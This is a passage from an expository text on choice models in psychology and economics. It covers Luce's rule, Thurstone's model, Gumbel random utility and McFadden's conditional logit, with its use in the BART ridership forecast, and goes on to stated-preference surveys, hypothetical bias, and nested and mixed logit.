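Line 2 is independence from irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the condition that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. Kenneth Arrow's condition of the same name instead concerns how a group's ranking of two options depends on its members' rankings. Line 2 also requires the ratio v(x)/v(y) to equal the observed odds, so any two sets of strengths that fit must be multiples of each other.

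If options A, B and C have strengths 4, 2 and 1, a person choosing among all three chooses A with probability 4/7, B with 2/7 and C with 1/7. Without C, she chooses A with probability 4/6, or 2/3. The odds of A over B are 2 to 1 either way, so C's 1/7 is split between them in that proportion. Without B, she chooses A over C with probability 4/5.

IIA is plausible when the options are clearly distinct, but it fails when one option nearly duplicates another, such as a red bus offered beside a yellow one. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, still give a reason to care about Luce's rule. We might rank one option above another if people choose it more often from a menu than they would choose the other in its place. This ranking makes sense only if it stays the same whatever else is on the menu. Gul and colleagues require this of groups of options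 as well as single ones, and prove that Luce's rule is the only one that meets the requirement when there is a sufficient variety of options and menus.

### Testing the rule on incomplete data

Luce's axiom compares choices from a large menu with choices from a smaller one. If an experimenter only ever offers pairs, there is nothing to compare, and the axiom holds trivially. For pairs the work falls to a different condition, the product rule:

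P(A over B) · P(B over C) · P(C over A) = P(B over A) · P(C over B) · P(A over C).

The two sides describe intransitive cycles of choices in opposite directions. Luce's rule allows these cycles, as long as both directions are equally common. Ann, Ben and Cas's results break this condition, because the left side is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/27 and the right side is 1/3 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/27. With only nine games per pair, this difference could easily be due to chance.

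Real experiments seldom cover every menu or every pair. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*, extend the product rule to any collection of menus. In one of their examples, people choose from the menu {a, b, c} and from the pairs {a, d}, {b, d} and {c, d}. These data cannot be used to test Luce's axiom or the original product rule, but they could still refute Luce's rule. Under Luce's rule, if a beats d more often than b does, then a must be stronger than b, so people should also choose a more often than b from {a, b, c}.

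If the experimenter drops that three-option menu, no result can refute Luce's rule, because one can always set the strength of d to 1 and the strength of every other option to its odds of being chosen over d. A perfect fit would therefore be no evidence for the rule.

Alós-Ferrer and Mihm also show when strengths are comparable. Suppose people choose between tea and coffee on one occasion, and between an apple, a pear and a plum on another. We could multiply the strengths of all the fruit by 100 without changing any prediction, so we can't tell from the data whether an apple is stronger than tea. We could find out by offering people a choice between tea and an apple. In general, the strengths of two options have a definite ratio only if a chain of overlapping menus links them.

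### How far apart the models are

Thurstone's theory starts from unobservable impressions and Luce's from observable choice frequencies, but they make almost the same predictions for choices between two options. Suppose a person chooses A over B two thirds of the time, and B over C two thirds of the time. How often should she choose A over C?

Suppose people choose A over B two thirds of the time, and B over C two thirds of the time. Luce's rule multiplies the odds, which are 2 to 1 for each of these pairs, so the odds of choosing A over C are 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80. Case V of Thurstone's law adds the distances between the options on the utility scale. A frequency of two thirds corresponds to a z of 0.431, so the distance between A and C is 0.861, which gives a probability of about 0.806 under the normal curve.

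Reliably separating 0.80 from 0.806 would take roughly 20,000 comparisons between A and C, even if the other two frequencies were known exactly. Distinguishing the models takes fewer comparisons when the frequencies are more lopsided. If A beats B and B beats C in 90 percent of choices, Luce's model predicts that C beats A in 1.2 percent of choices, while Thurstone's predicts 0.5 percent.

*The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) reports that Luce published a table of such near-coincidences in 1959. It also discusses a third theory, which the biologist Richard Dawkins proposed in 1969. In this theory, an option is acceptable when a fluctuating level of excitation exceeds its threshold, and the animal picks at random if both options are acceptable. For the example above, Dawkins's formula gives 1 − 2 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.78. Dawkins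 had collected a great deal of data on choices between two options, and all three theories fitted them very well.

Menus of three options are more informative. The table is based on scale values with which Thurstone's model reproduces the frequency of two thirds for both adjacent pairs, and on the assumption that the person picks the option with the strongest of three independent impressions.

| Choice | Luce | Thurstone, Case V |
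|---|---|---|
| A over C, from the pair | 0.800 | 0.806 |
| A, from all three | 0.571 | 0.593 |
| B, from all three | 0.286 | 0.287 |
| C, from all three | 0.143 | 0.121 |

If the pair frequencies were known exactly, about 1,000 choices from the full menu would be enough to tell 0.143 from 0.121. In practice, researchers have often chosen between the models for convenience, since Luce's rule is a simple fraction while the normal model requires an integral for every menu of three or more options.

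### Random utility

Marschak brought Thurstone's approach into economics, and in 1960 he and the mathematician Henry Block studied a general family of such theories. In a random utility model, each option's utility on a given occasion is

U(x) = u(x) + ε(x),

where u(x) is a fixed part and ε(x) is random noise. The person picks the option with the highest total. The noise may come from passing moods and lapses of attention, or from circumstances that matter to the person but that the observer can't see. Normal noise gives Thurstone's model.

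Block and Marschak showed that Luce's rule also belongs to this family, as Gul and colleagues recount. Eric Holman and Anthony Marley then found a form of noise that produces it, and Luce and Suppes reported their result in 1965. The noise has to be independent for each option and follow the Gumbel distribution, also known as the double exponential or type I extreme-value distribution:

P(ε ≤ t) = exp(−e^−t).

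The distribution of the largest of many random values can approach the Gumbel distribution. The Gumbel's peak is slightly to the left of its mean, and its right tail is longer than its left. Yellott gives a short proof of Holman and Marley's result that treats the options as alarm clocks, where the chosen option is the one whose clock rings first.

1. If Y is a random waiting time with P(Y > y) = e^−y, then −ln Y has the Gumbel distribution. So write ε(x) = −ln Y(x), with a separate Y for each option.
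2. Let v(x) = e^u(x). The total utility is then U(x) = ln v(x) − ln Y(x) = −ln(Y(x)/v(x)). The option with the highest utility is the one with the smallest value of Y(x)/v(x).
3. Treat Y(x)/v(x) as the time at which x's clock rings. The probability that it has not rung by time t is e^−v(x)t, so a stronger option has a clock that tends to ring sooner.
4. The probability density for x's clock ringing at time t, while all the others are still silent, is v(x)e^−v(x)t multiplied by e^−v(y)t for every other option y. This equals v(x)e^−Vt, where V is the sum of all the strengths.
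5. Adding up over all times t from zero onwards gives v(x)/V, which is Luce's rule.

With strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the clocks ring on average four, two and one times per minute. Together they average seven rings per minute, and A's clock rings first with probability 4/7.

The Luce choice rule can be written with exponentials of utility as P(x) = e^u(x)/Σ e^u(y). Economists call this the logit model and usually make u a weighted sum of an option's attributes. Computer scientists call it softmax, and some reinforcement learning algorithms use it to choose actions.

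### Is Gumbel noise the only kind that works?

Holman and Marley had shown that Gumbel noise is sufficient for Luce's rule. McFadden and Yellott independently proved the converse, that only Gumbel noise produces the rule, provided that the noise is independent and identically distributed across options and that no choice is certain, however far apart the options are. McFadden's proof, published in 1974, also needed a technical assumption about the shape of the noise, and Yellott's first proof needed a different one. In 1977 Yellott gave a proof that needed neither assumption.

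He also showed that the converse fails if people choose only between pairs. In that case, Luce's rule only requires the difference between two noise terms to follow a logistic distribution. Some distributions other than the Gumbel also meet this requirement, though Yellott found them unappealing. Once people choose from triples as well, only Gumbel noise reproduces Luce's rule.

We must also assume that the noise is independent across options. Suppose a good mood adds the same random amount to the utility of every option. The option that was highest before is still highest, so the choice doesn't change. We could add shared noise of any distribution to a model without changing its predictions. Yellott therefore concluded that we cannot infer the noise distribution from choices unless we assume independence.

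Yellott explains the special status of Gumbel noise with a thought experiment about drinks. A person may take one drink from a tray holding a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk. Another tray holds ten identical cups of coffee, ten of tea and ten glasses of milk. It seems reasonable that she should be equally likely to choose coffee from either tray.

Under Luce's rule, offering ten cups of each drink leaves the shares unchanged, because strengths of 40, 20 and 10 give the same shares as 4, 2 and 1. In a random utility model with separate noise for every cup, the person in effect compares the best of ten coffees with the best of ten teas and the best of ten milks. If the noise is normal, the best of ten varies less than a single cup, so the differences between the drinks matter more and her favourite gains share as the number of cups grows. The best of ten Gumbel values has the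 same spread as a single one and is higher by ln 10 for every drink, so the shares stay the same. Yellott proved that, within this class of models, only Gumbel noise keeps the shares constant for any number of copies.

The thought experiment assumes that each of the ten identical cups has its own independent noise, but a person in the mood for coffee today presumably finds all ten more appealing. The argument therefore explains the mathematics of the Gumbel distribution better than it justifies using that distribution to describe people.

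### Strong preferences and careless choices

To see what choice frequencies can measure, give the noise an adjustable size s. The probability of choosing A over B becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B))/s).

Only the ratio (u(A) − u(B))/s affects the choice. A careful judge with weak preferences might have a utility difference of 0.69 and noise of size 1, while a careless judge with strong preferences might have a difference of 6.9 and noise of size 10. Each picks A over B two thirds of the time. If all their other utility differences are also in the ratio 1 to 10, the two judges will choose with the same probabilities from every menu, so observing more choices cannot distinguish them.

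Researchers usually set s to 1, which makes the noise the unit of utility. This is harmless for predicting choices under the same conditions or comparing one person's utility gaps. If a person picks A over B with odds of 2 to 1, and A over C with odds of 4 to 1, the utility gap between A and C is twice the gap between A and B (ln 4 = 2 × ln 2). The zero is also arbitrary, since multiplying every strength by a constant adds the same amount to every utility.

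Setting s to 1 can make comparisons between people or conditions misleading. A judge who is tired or looking at a confusing display chooses less consistently, so all her estimated utility differences shrink towards zero, as though she cared less about the options. Her choices alone cannot show whether her tastes changed or only her attention.

Even one person's utility gaps are hard to compare if some options are noisier than others. Thurstone allowed for this by giving each option its own dispersion, but Case V and Luce's rule do not. For example, someone may much prefer one unfamiliar dish to another but choose between them erratically because she can hardly imagine either. She may choose between two familiar dishes with the same frequencies even though her preference is much weaker.

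Choice frequencies pooled across a group are also ambiguous. If two thirds of a group's choices favour tea over coffee, each person may pick tea two times out of three, or two thirds of the people may always pick tea and the rest never do. The frequency measures how close tea and coffee are for each person only in the first case. In the second, it is the share of people who prefer tea and doesn't measure how strongly they prefer it. Thurstone knew that moving from one judge making many repeated comparisons to many judges making one comparison each required an extra assumption. He thought it safe as long as prejudice did not split the group.

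### What response times add

Recording how long each decision takes might separate caution from strength of preference. Experimenters have long had such records, and Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, count Mosteller and Nogee's work among the early examples. Psychologists commonly assume that a larger difference in utility makes a choice faster and less prone to error, an assumption that *Algorithmic Decision Processes* (2023) states precisely.

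Echenique and colleagues mainly use the drift-diffusion model, in which a person comparing A with B accumulates evidence. The evidence starts at zero and moves randomly, but it also drifts towards A at an average speed d, which represents the strength of her preference. She picks A if the evidence reaches the upper boundary b first, and B if it reaches the lower boundary −b first. The more cautious she is, the further these boundaries are from zero.

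The model makes two predictions:

- The probability of choosing A is 1/(1 + e^−2bd). This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with 2bd in place of the utility difference. Choices alone therefore reveal only the product of caution and preference.
- The average time is (b/d) · m, where m is the probability of choosing A minus the probability of choosing B. Dividing m by the average time gives d/b.

If we know both bd and d/b, we can multiply them to get d², and then find d and b separately. Suppose a hasty judge has d = 1 and b = 0.5, and a cautious one has d = 0.5 and b = 1. Both have bd = 0.5, so both pick A 73 percent of the time. But their average times are 0.23 and 0.92 in the model's units, and the cautious judge's longer time shows that her preference is weaker.

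To make this separation, Echenique and colleagues fix the size of the random movement in the evidence at 1 for everyone. If a person's drift, boundaries and random movement were all twice as large, her choices and response times would stay the same. So although response times distinguish a hasty judge from a cautious one, they still measure preference in units of this random movement. Measured response times also include the time a person takes to read the question. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) treats this as a separate quantity, because the model describes only the time she spends deciding.

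Echenique and colleagues applied their method to an earlier experiment in which 100 people chose between an amount of money immediately and $10 after a delay. For each person, they estimated the model from 100 choices and predicted about 40 others. They got 7.5 percent of the predictions wrong using choices alone and 6.3 percent wrong when they added response times, an improvement of about half a choice per person. Adding response times also raised the estimated patience of almost 90 percent of the people.

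The better predictions are evidence that response times contain information about preferences. They don't test whether the model can compare the strength of one person's preferences with another's, because predicting which option someone will pick requires only the sign of their drift. The model also probably overestimates how much people's response times vary, since about 95 percent of the observed times fell within one predicted standard deviation of the predicted mean, more than one would normally expect.

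## Estimating utility from everyday and survey choices: McFadden's conditional logit

Luce's rule gives every option its own strength, which an observer can estimate only after people have chosen among the options. In 1965 Phoebe Cottingham, a graduate student at Berkeley, was studying how California's highway department chose freeway routes. The department routed each freeway only once, so she could not estimate a route's strength by counting how often the department preferred it to another.

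Cottingham asked the economist Daniel McFadden for help. He made the strength of each route depend on attributes she could measure. According to David Henderson's short biography of McFadden, McFadden did not finish until 1968, well after she had completed her thesis.

### Utility as a weighted sum

McFadden wrote the fixed part of an option's utility as

V(i) = β₁x₁(i) + β₂x₂(i) + … + βₖxₖ(i),

where each x is an attribute of option i and each β is the weight on that attribute. For a freeway, x₁ might be the cost of construction and x₂ the number of homes in the way. Putting V into Luce's rule gives the conditional logit model:

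P(i) = e^V(i) / Σ e^V(j), where the sum runs over the available options.

The weights are the same for every route, although the attributes differ. A decision about a freeway in one county therefore helps predict decisions in another, and the model requires estimating only a few weights instead of hundreds of separate strengths.

Logit models with several options already existed when McFadden published his version in 1974. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000) credits him with deriving the model from an economic theory of how a population chooses. Psychologists had treated a person's choice as inherently random. In McFadden's theory, each person knows what she wants and picks it, and the Gumbel noise stands for tastes and circumstances that the researcher cannot see. Two commuters with the same income and journey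 may choose differently because one likes to read on the bus.

This interpretation suits a planner, who needs to know how many people will take the bus rather than how often any one of them will change her mind. It also departed from the usual practice in economics. In *Economic Choices*, McFadden (2000) recalls that economists had applied demand theory to market totals as if they came from a single representative consumer, and had attributed any misfit to errors in the data. That approach can work for sugar, which people buy in varying amounts. But most households own one refrigerator, as Henderson points out, and most workers use the same means of transport nearly every day.

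The weighted sum can also include facts about the person choosing, such as income. These facts must affect the options' utilities differently, because adding the same amount to every utility doesn't change any choice. For example, the researcher can give income a separate weight for the car, or divide the cost of each trip by the traveller's wage.

### What the estimation program does

The program looks for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. For any trial set of weights, it calculates the probability of the option that each person actually chose and multiplies these probabilities together. The product is the likelihood. Since a product of hundreds of probabilities is tiny, the program works with its logarithm:

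ln L(β) = Σ [Vₙ(cₙ) − ln Σ e^Vₙ(j)],

where cₙ is the option that person n chose, the outer sum runs over all the people, and the inner sum runs over the options that person n had.

Suppose the bus takes 10 minutes longer than the car for 100 commuters, and 30 of them take the bus. For another 100 commuters it takes 20 minutes longer, and 20 of them take it. Travel time is the only attribute. The bus riders spend 30 × 10 + 20 × 20 = 700 extra minutes travelling. The program starts with a weight of zero, which would put half of each group on the bus and produce 1,500 extra minutes. That is too many, so the program makes the weight negative. It calculates the size of each step by dividing the remaining gap by the rate at which the gap changes with the weight.

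| Weight per minute | Extra minutes the model predicts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 |
| −0.0640 | 780 |
| −0.0729 | 703 |
| −0.0733 | 700 |

The search stops when the predicted total equals the observed total. In a larger model, the two totals match for every attribute, just as the best-fitting Bradley–Terry strengths reproduce each player's total wins. The log-likelihood has no lower peaks where the search could get stuck, so the program reaches the same answer from any starting point, provided the data can separate the attributes and no combination of weights predicts every choice perfectly. A sharper peak means a more precise estimate, and here the standard error is about 0.011.

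With a weight of −0.0733, the model predicts about 32 bus riders in the first group and 19 in the second, close to the actual 30 and 20. Adding a constant to the car's utility makes the fit exact. The constant is 0.31, and the weight on time shrinks to −0.054. The constant represents whatever else people like about cars, such as not having to wait in the rain. Without it, the weight on time included some of that appeal.

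### Demand for a train that does not exist

In 1970 transport planners mostly used gravity models. As McFadden explains in Access Magazine, a planner divided a city into zones and used a household survey to count the trips between them. The planner assumed that the number of trips between two zones was proportional to their sizes, measured by residents or jobs, and inversely proportional to the travel time. The models are named after Newton's law of gravity, which has a similar form.

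McFadden criticized these models for adding up trips, which threw away information about individuals, such as whether someone had a car available when she needed to travel. He also complained that the models were no help to a city that wanted to reroute a bus line or build a railway.

A conditional logit model of travel choice assigns weights to attributes such as time and cost rather than to modes such as car and bus. A planner can therefore calculate the utility of a train that does not exist from its fare, its speed and the walk to the station, using weights estimated from journeys that people already make.

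Suppose the utilities for one type of commuter are −2 for the car and −3 for the bus. The model predicts that 73.1 percent of these commuters drive and 26.9 percent take the bus. If the planned train has a utility of −3.5, the shares become 62.9 percent for the car, 23.1 percent for the bus and 14.0 percent for the train. To forecast shares for the city, researchers repeat this calculation for every commuter in a representative sample and average the results.

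This example shows two weaknesses of the method. First, the constant for the car came from observing people who drive, but nobody takes the train yet, so the planner has to guess the train's constant, perhaps by using the one for the bus. Second, the model assumes independence from irrelevant alternatives, so the train must take the same proportion of passengers from the car and the bus. Both shares fall by 14 percent, although a train might well appeal more to people who already use public transport. Later versions of the model, such as nested and mixed logit, relax this requirement.

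In 1984, Jerry Hausman and McFadden published a test of the requirement. The researcher drops some options, along with everyone who chose them, and estimates the weights again. If the requirement holds, the new weights should differ from the old ones only by chance.

### What the commuter model measured

McFadden worked out travel models for Pittsburgh in 1971, then looked for a harder test. The Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), an electric railway, was under construction around San Francisco, and his team decided to forecast how many people would use it before it opened. They estimated a model of how people choose to commute, using the choices of 771 workers who at the time could travel by car or bus.

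The weight on walking was −0.0689 per minute. Adding ten minutes of walking therefore lowers a mode's utility by 0.689 and multiplies its odds against any other mode by exp(−0.689), or about one half. In the example above, moving the station ten minutes further away would cut the train's share from 14.0 to 7.6 percent. The share falls by slightly less than half because the shares of the other modes grow.

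The weights also show how people trade time for money. The weight on time in a car was −0.0644 per minute. The weight on cost was −0.0284, with the cost of each trip divided by the traveller's wage, so that one unit of cost was one minute's pay. If a drive becomes a minute longer, utility falls by 0.0644. To make up for this, the trip has to become cheaper by

0.0644 / 0.0284 = 2.27 minutes' pay.

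In this model, then, avoiding an hour of driving is worth about 227 percent of the hourly wage, or $13.60 for someone who earns $6 an hour. The same calculation gives 243 percent for walking.

These ratios avoid one of the ambiguities in choice frequencies. Carelessness shrinks all of a traveller's weights in the same proportion, so dividing one weight by another cancels the effect. Researchers can therefore compare the value of time between two groups even if one chooses less consistently.

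Still, 227 percent is surprisingly high. It implies that people would give up more than two hours' pay to avoid one hour of driving. The estimate is sensitive to the weight on cost, the smaller of the two weights. If that weight were actually −0.04, driving time would be worth 161 percent of the wage.

In later remarks on perception, McFadden notes that people respond more strongly to money they hand over, such as a parking charge, than to indirect costs such as the depreciation of their car. If a researcher counts both as the cost of driving, the weight on cost could come out too small, making travellers' time seem more valuable than it is. If the longest drives are through the heaviest traffic, the weight on car time will also partly measure how much people dislike traffic jams.

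### The BART forecast

The team surveyed commuters in 1972 and carried out a larger survey in 1973, with a grant from the National Science Foundation and the cooperation of the regional transport commission. They interviewed the same people again in 1975, once BART was running.

| | BART's share of work trips |
|---|---|
| Official forecast, 1973 | about 15% |
| Forecast from the team's surveys and models | 6.3% |
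| Actual share, 1975 | 6.2% |

McFadden describes the official forecast as loosely based on gravity models, "with a dollop of BART boosterism". A planner without the boosterism might have got a lower number from the same gravity model, so the comparison does not cleanly test one method against the other.

The agreement between 6.3 and 6.2 percent was also partly luck. In a random sample of 771 commuters, chance alone would typically move a share of this size by almost a percentage point in either direction. McFadden says the team was, to some extent, "right for the wrong reasons". It overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport, and so underestimated how many passengers would need a car or bus to reach a station. It also overestimated how many people would keep using the bus once BART was available.

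Overestimating people's willingness to walk raises the BART forecast by making distant stations look more attractive than they are, while overestimating how many passengers stay with the bus lowers it. The model's structure may have contributed to both errors. Before BART opened, the walks in the data were mostly short ones to bus stops, and a weight that fits those may not fit longer walks to a railway station. The model also assumes that a new option takes the same proportion of users from every existing one, which would leave too many people on the bus if BART was a closer substitute for the bus than for the car.

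The test nevertheless shows that everyday choices contain enough information for a useful forecast of total demand. It gives less support to the individual weights, because different weights can produce the same total. A planner who used the model to decide how much station parking to build would have built too little.

Even so, the method spread widely. When McFadden looked back on the project about 25 years after it ended, planners in London, Paris and Hong Kong were using the method, as were researchers in marketing, finance and political science. John Rust had extended it to sequences of decisions. McFadden added that, as far as he knew, BART's own management was unaware that the tools had changed since 1970.

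### Attributes that move together

McFadden later concluded that planners could have learned more about BART's appeal by describing it to people in detail and asking what they would do. Economists call such answers stated preferences.

Surveys of this sort can overcome a basic weakness of market data. Suppose a shop sells three brands of paper towel, priced at $2, $3 and $4, with absorbencies of 4, 6 and 8 on some scale. Shoppers buy all three equally often. Weights of −1 per dollar and 0.5 per unit of absorbency explain this, because they give each towel a utility of zero. But weights of −2 and 1 do too, so nobody can tell from the sales whether shoppers care a little or a lot about both attributes.

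In a survey, an experimenter can add a towel that costs $4 but has an absorbency of only 6, which a shop would struggle to sell beside the equally absorbent $3 towel. If people choose between this towel and the $2 one, the smaller weights predict that 73 percent will choose the $2 towel, and the larger weights predict 88 percent. The experimenter can therefore use their answers to distinguish between the two explanations.

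Competition tends to remove such products from real shelves, so collecting more sales records doesn't solve the problem. The second part of a two-part review, *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021), adds that researchers using market data often don't know which options a person considered or what attributes the rejected options had. In a survey, researchers set the options and their attributes themselves.

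Market prices can also mislead because they respond to demand. If a towel is popular for a quality the researcher hasn't measured, such as softness, the shop may charge more for it. Shoppers will then appear not to mind high prices. An experimenter can avoid this problem by setting prices without regard to popularity.

### From conjoint measurement to choice experiments

Thurstone's questions about hats and shoes in 1930 were an early attempt to collect stated preferences, but economists largely ignored the idea for forty years. In *Foundations of Stated Preference Elicitation*, Ben-Akiva, McFadden and Train (2019) retell the objections that Harold Hotelling and Ragnar Frisch raised when Thurstone presented his work. One objection was that his curves could not predict how demand responds to prices. Ben-Akiva and his co-authors think he could have fixed this by including in each bundle the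 money left over for everything else. They consider it a more serious failing that he never checked whether answering his questions was similar enough to shopping for the answers to predict purchases.

Interest revived with conjoint measurement, a theory that Luce and the statistician John Tukey published in 1964. It obtains an interval scale from trade-offs between attributes, without gambles or choice frequencies. Suppose a tenant is indifferent between a flat that costs $1,000 a month with a 60-minute commute and one that costs $1,100 with a 50-minute commute. She is also indifferent between $1,000 with 50 minutes and $1,100 with 35 minutes. If the utility of a flat is the sum of a part for rent and a part for commuting, cutting the commute from 60 to 50 minutes is worth as much to her as cutting it from 50 to 35, because each cut exactly offsets the same rise in rent.

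The theory also specifies when a sum of this kind is possible. Suppose another tenant prefers a 35-minute commute at $1,100 to a 50-minute commute at $1,000, and a 50-minute commute at $1,200 to a 60-minute commute at $1,100. She must then prefer 35 minutes at $1,200 to 60 minutes at $1,000. This follows from writing each preference as an inequality between sums and adding the two inequalities, because the utilities of a 50-minute commute and of a rent of $1,100 appear on both sides and cancel. If her answers violate this condition, no separate scales for rent and commuting can represent them.

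Market researchers turned the theory into conjoint analysis. They described products by their attributes and asked people to rank the attributes by importance and rate the levels of each. Companies used the results to group customers and target advertisements. According to Ben-Akiva and colleagues, however, the ratings did not reliably predict demand. A person can rate both low price and high quality as very important without revealing which she would give up if she could not have both.

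In 1983 Jordan Louviere and George Woodworth replaced the ratings with choices. In the choice experiments that followed, people see a series of menus and pick the product they like best from each. A menu of paper towels might list each product's price, number of sheets, absorbency, wet strength and brand. In 1986 McFadden showed how to analyse these choices with the same random utility models used for real purchases. Louviere, Flynn and Carson later argued that conjoint analysis and choice experiments are different paradigms, and that conjoint analysis is generally unsuitable for applied economics. Many market researchers still use "conjoint" for both.

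Five attributes with three levels each make 243 possible towels and 29,403 possible pairs, far too many to ask about. Experimenters therefore select a small set in which the attributes vary independently of one another. With three attributes at two levels, four of the eight possible towels are enough:

| Towel | Price | Absorbency | Strength when wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2 | low | high |
| B | $2 | high | low |
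| C | $4 | low | low |
| D | $4 | high | high |

For any two attributes, each of the four combinations of levels appears exactly once. High absorbency comes with a low price as often as with a high one, so the effect of absorbency can be separated from the effect of price.

With only half of the towels, the experimenter cannot tell whether people like strength or care more about absorbency in an expensive towel than in a cheap one. The experimenter also has to combine the towels into sensible menus. A menu of just towels A and C would waste a question, because C costs more than A and is no better in any respect.

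### Hypothetical bias

Wallis and Friedman had rejected experiments with imaginary goods because people's answers had no consequences for them. Economists now use the term "hypothetical bias" for the difference between estimates from hypothetical choices and estimates from choices with real consequences. For example, a person may say she would pay $10 for a towel made from recycled paper, but then not buy it at that price.

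The first part of *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 57 studies that compared hypothetical choices with real or more realistic ones. Health studies often found little bias, while studies of consumer goods and transport usually found a good deal. Results for environmental goods were mixed. Earlier reviews, mostly of surveys that ask people directly for a price, found that the bias changed estimated values by a factor of 1.2 to 3.13. Those reviews disagree about whether choosing from a menu reduces the bias.

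The bias affects some results more than others. Haghani and colleagues report that many studies overestimate how many people will buy anything at all, or how much they will pay in total, but still get the trade-offs between attributes right after correcting for differences in noise. This makes sense if hypothetical questions mainly make it too easy to say yes. A shopper who wouldn't really buy either of two towels may still know how much extra absorbency would justify an extra dollar.

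That pattern supports the main defence of surveys, which is that researchers can calibrate them on real choices. In a simple version, the researcher assumes that

V(real) = a + b·V(survey),

where V is the utility of buying a product compared with buying nothing. The constant a corrects for people who say yes too readily, and b corrects for the difference in noise. The trade-offs between attributes still come from the survey.

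Suppose two existing towels have survey utilities of 1 and 3, so that 73 and 95 percent of people say they would buy them. In shops that stock only one of the two, 20 and 40 percent actually do. These correspond to real utilities of −1.39 and −0.41, which give b = 0.49 and a = −1.88. For a new towel with a survey utility of 2, the calibrated model predicts that 29 percent of people will buy it, compared with 88 percent from the uncorrected survey.

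Two products will always fit this formula exactly, because it has two unknowns. A researcher needs sales of at least a third product to test whether the correction carries over to other products. Ben-Akiva and colleagues think that choice surveys have passed enough tests of this kind in market research to show some of the conditions in which they work. They limit this conclusion to consumer products and decline to judge surveys about public goods.

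Haghani and colleagues also describe some encouraging results outside the supermarket. In two early environmental studies, Wiktor Adamowicz and his co-authors found that stated and revealed choices could lead to similar conclusions after a correction for noise. John Whitehead and his co-authors studied visits to beaches and reliably estimated how demand responds to cost, although people overstated or understated how many trips they would make. A planner could use such results to compare two improvements to a beach, but would need real visitor counts to decide how large the car park should be.

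The benchmark in many of these studies is imperfect. Of the environmental studies in the review, 13 compared hypothetical choices with a version in which the experimenter later picked one choice at random and carried it out. Participants usually spent money that the researchers had just given them. Making a choice binding gives people a reason to be careful, but it doesn't reproduce an ordinary decision about spending one's own wages.

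Real payments may not remove the bias when a good has moral significance. In 2012 Olof Johansson-Stenman and Henrik Svedsäter compared hypothetical and real choices about donations to a wildlife campaign and about a voucher, and found significant bias only for the donations. Their explanation was that people enjoy seeing themselves as generous, which costs nothing in a hypothetical survey. They added that people who donate real money in an experiment may be partly paying for this feeling, so their choices could also overstate the value of the wildlife.

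Calibration is hardest for goods of this kind, such as forests and clean coastlines, because economists have no record of people buying them. Christian Vossler and his co-authors proposed a different remedy in 2012, showing that hypothetical choices about public goods can be truthful if people believe their answers have more than a weak chance of influencing policy. The survey then works somewhat like a vote, and people who exaggerate could end up paying for something they don't want.

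## Where choices do not reveal a stable utility

The models described so far treat a person's tastes as settled before she sees the menu. McFadden (2013), in *The New Science of Pleasure*, calls this a fundamental assumption of standard consumer theory, which allows tastes to differ between people but not to depend on the options a person faces. If the assumption fails, a utility estimated from one menu, or from one way of asking, may not apply to another. Since 1960 economists and psychologists have found many such failures. A better description of the noise accounts for some of them, but others raise doubts about whether a stable utility exists.

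### The red bus and the blue bus

The economist Gerard Debreu raised the best-known objection to Luce's rule in 1960. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) retells his example. A music lover choosing between a recording of Beethoven's Eighth Symphony and one of the Debussy quartet is more likely to pick the Beethoven. Then the shop adds a second recording of the Eighth, by the same orchestra under another conductor. The Debussy is now her most likely choice, because when she is in the mood for Beethoven, she sometimes picks one recording of the Eighth and sometimes the other.

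Suppose a listener has a 60 percent chance of choosing a Beethoven recording and a 40 percent chance of choosing a Debussy. When a second Beethoven recording is added, her chances become 30 percent for each Beethoven and 40 percent for the Debussy. In Luce's model, the original Beethoven must be stronger than the Debussy to fit the first set of chances and weaker to fit the second, so no single set of strengths fits both.

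Transport researchers use an example in which half of a town's commuters drive and half take a blue bus. The bus company adds a red bus that differs only in colour, and commuters who compare the two buses pick each half the time. All three options then have equal strength, so Luce's rule predicts that each will get a third of the commuters. But we would expect half to still drive and a quarter to take each bus. Luce's rule predicts that the buses' combined share will rise to two thirds with a second colour, and to 90 percent with nine colours.

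The error comes from the independent noise, as in Yellott's example of the identical cups of coffee.

### Repairing the model

McFadden's nested logit (1978) groups similar options into "nests" whose noise is correlated. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 describes how distinct the options in a nest are. For the buses,

P(any bus) = e^λI / (e^V(car) + e^λI), where I = ln Σ exp(V(j)/λ) and the sum runs over the buses.

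If every V is zero, two buses give e^λI = 2^λ. The shares are then:

| λ | Car | Each bus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Luce's rule) | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.414 | 0.293 |
| 0.2 | 0.465 | 0.267 |
| close to 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

Independence from irrelevant alternatives still holds between the two buses, but no longer between a bus and the car.

The researcher has to choose the nests, so a planner forecasting demand for a new ferry must decide in advance whether it belongs with the buses. Estimating λ also requires data on more than one menu, because shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 from a single menu fit Luce's rule exactly, with strengths of 2, 1 and 1. The researcher has to see what commuters do when a bus line closes or one fare changes.

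Mixed logit keeps Luce's rule for each person but lets the weights vary between people. Suppose half the commuters give the car a utility of 4, the other half give it −4, and everyone gives every bus a utility of zero. With one bus, the car's share is 50 percent. Adding a second bus mostly divides the existing bus riders between the two buses, and few car commuters switch, so the car keeps 48.7 percent and each bus gets 25.7 percent.

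In mixed logit, the researcher must assume how tastes are distributed in the population, such as a bell curve for the weight on price. The program then averages the choice probabilities over that distribution. This was slow on older computers, which limited the method's popularity. McFadden and Kenneth Train proved in 2000 that, under quite general conditions, mixed logit can approximate any random utility model. Rieskamp and colleagues see a drawback in this flexibility, because a researcher can fit many similarity effects after the fact but can seldom predict them for a new option.

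Mixed logit also attributes the effect to differences between people, whereas Debreu's music lover is one person. Amos Tversky proposed a theory for her in 1972, called elimination by aspects:

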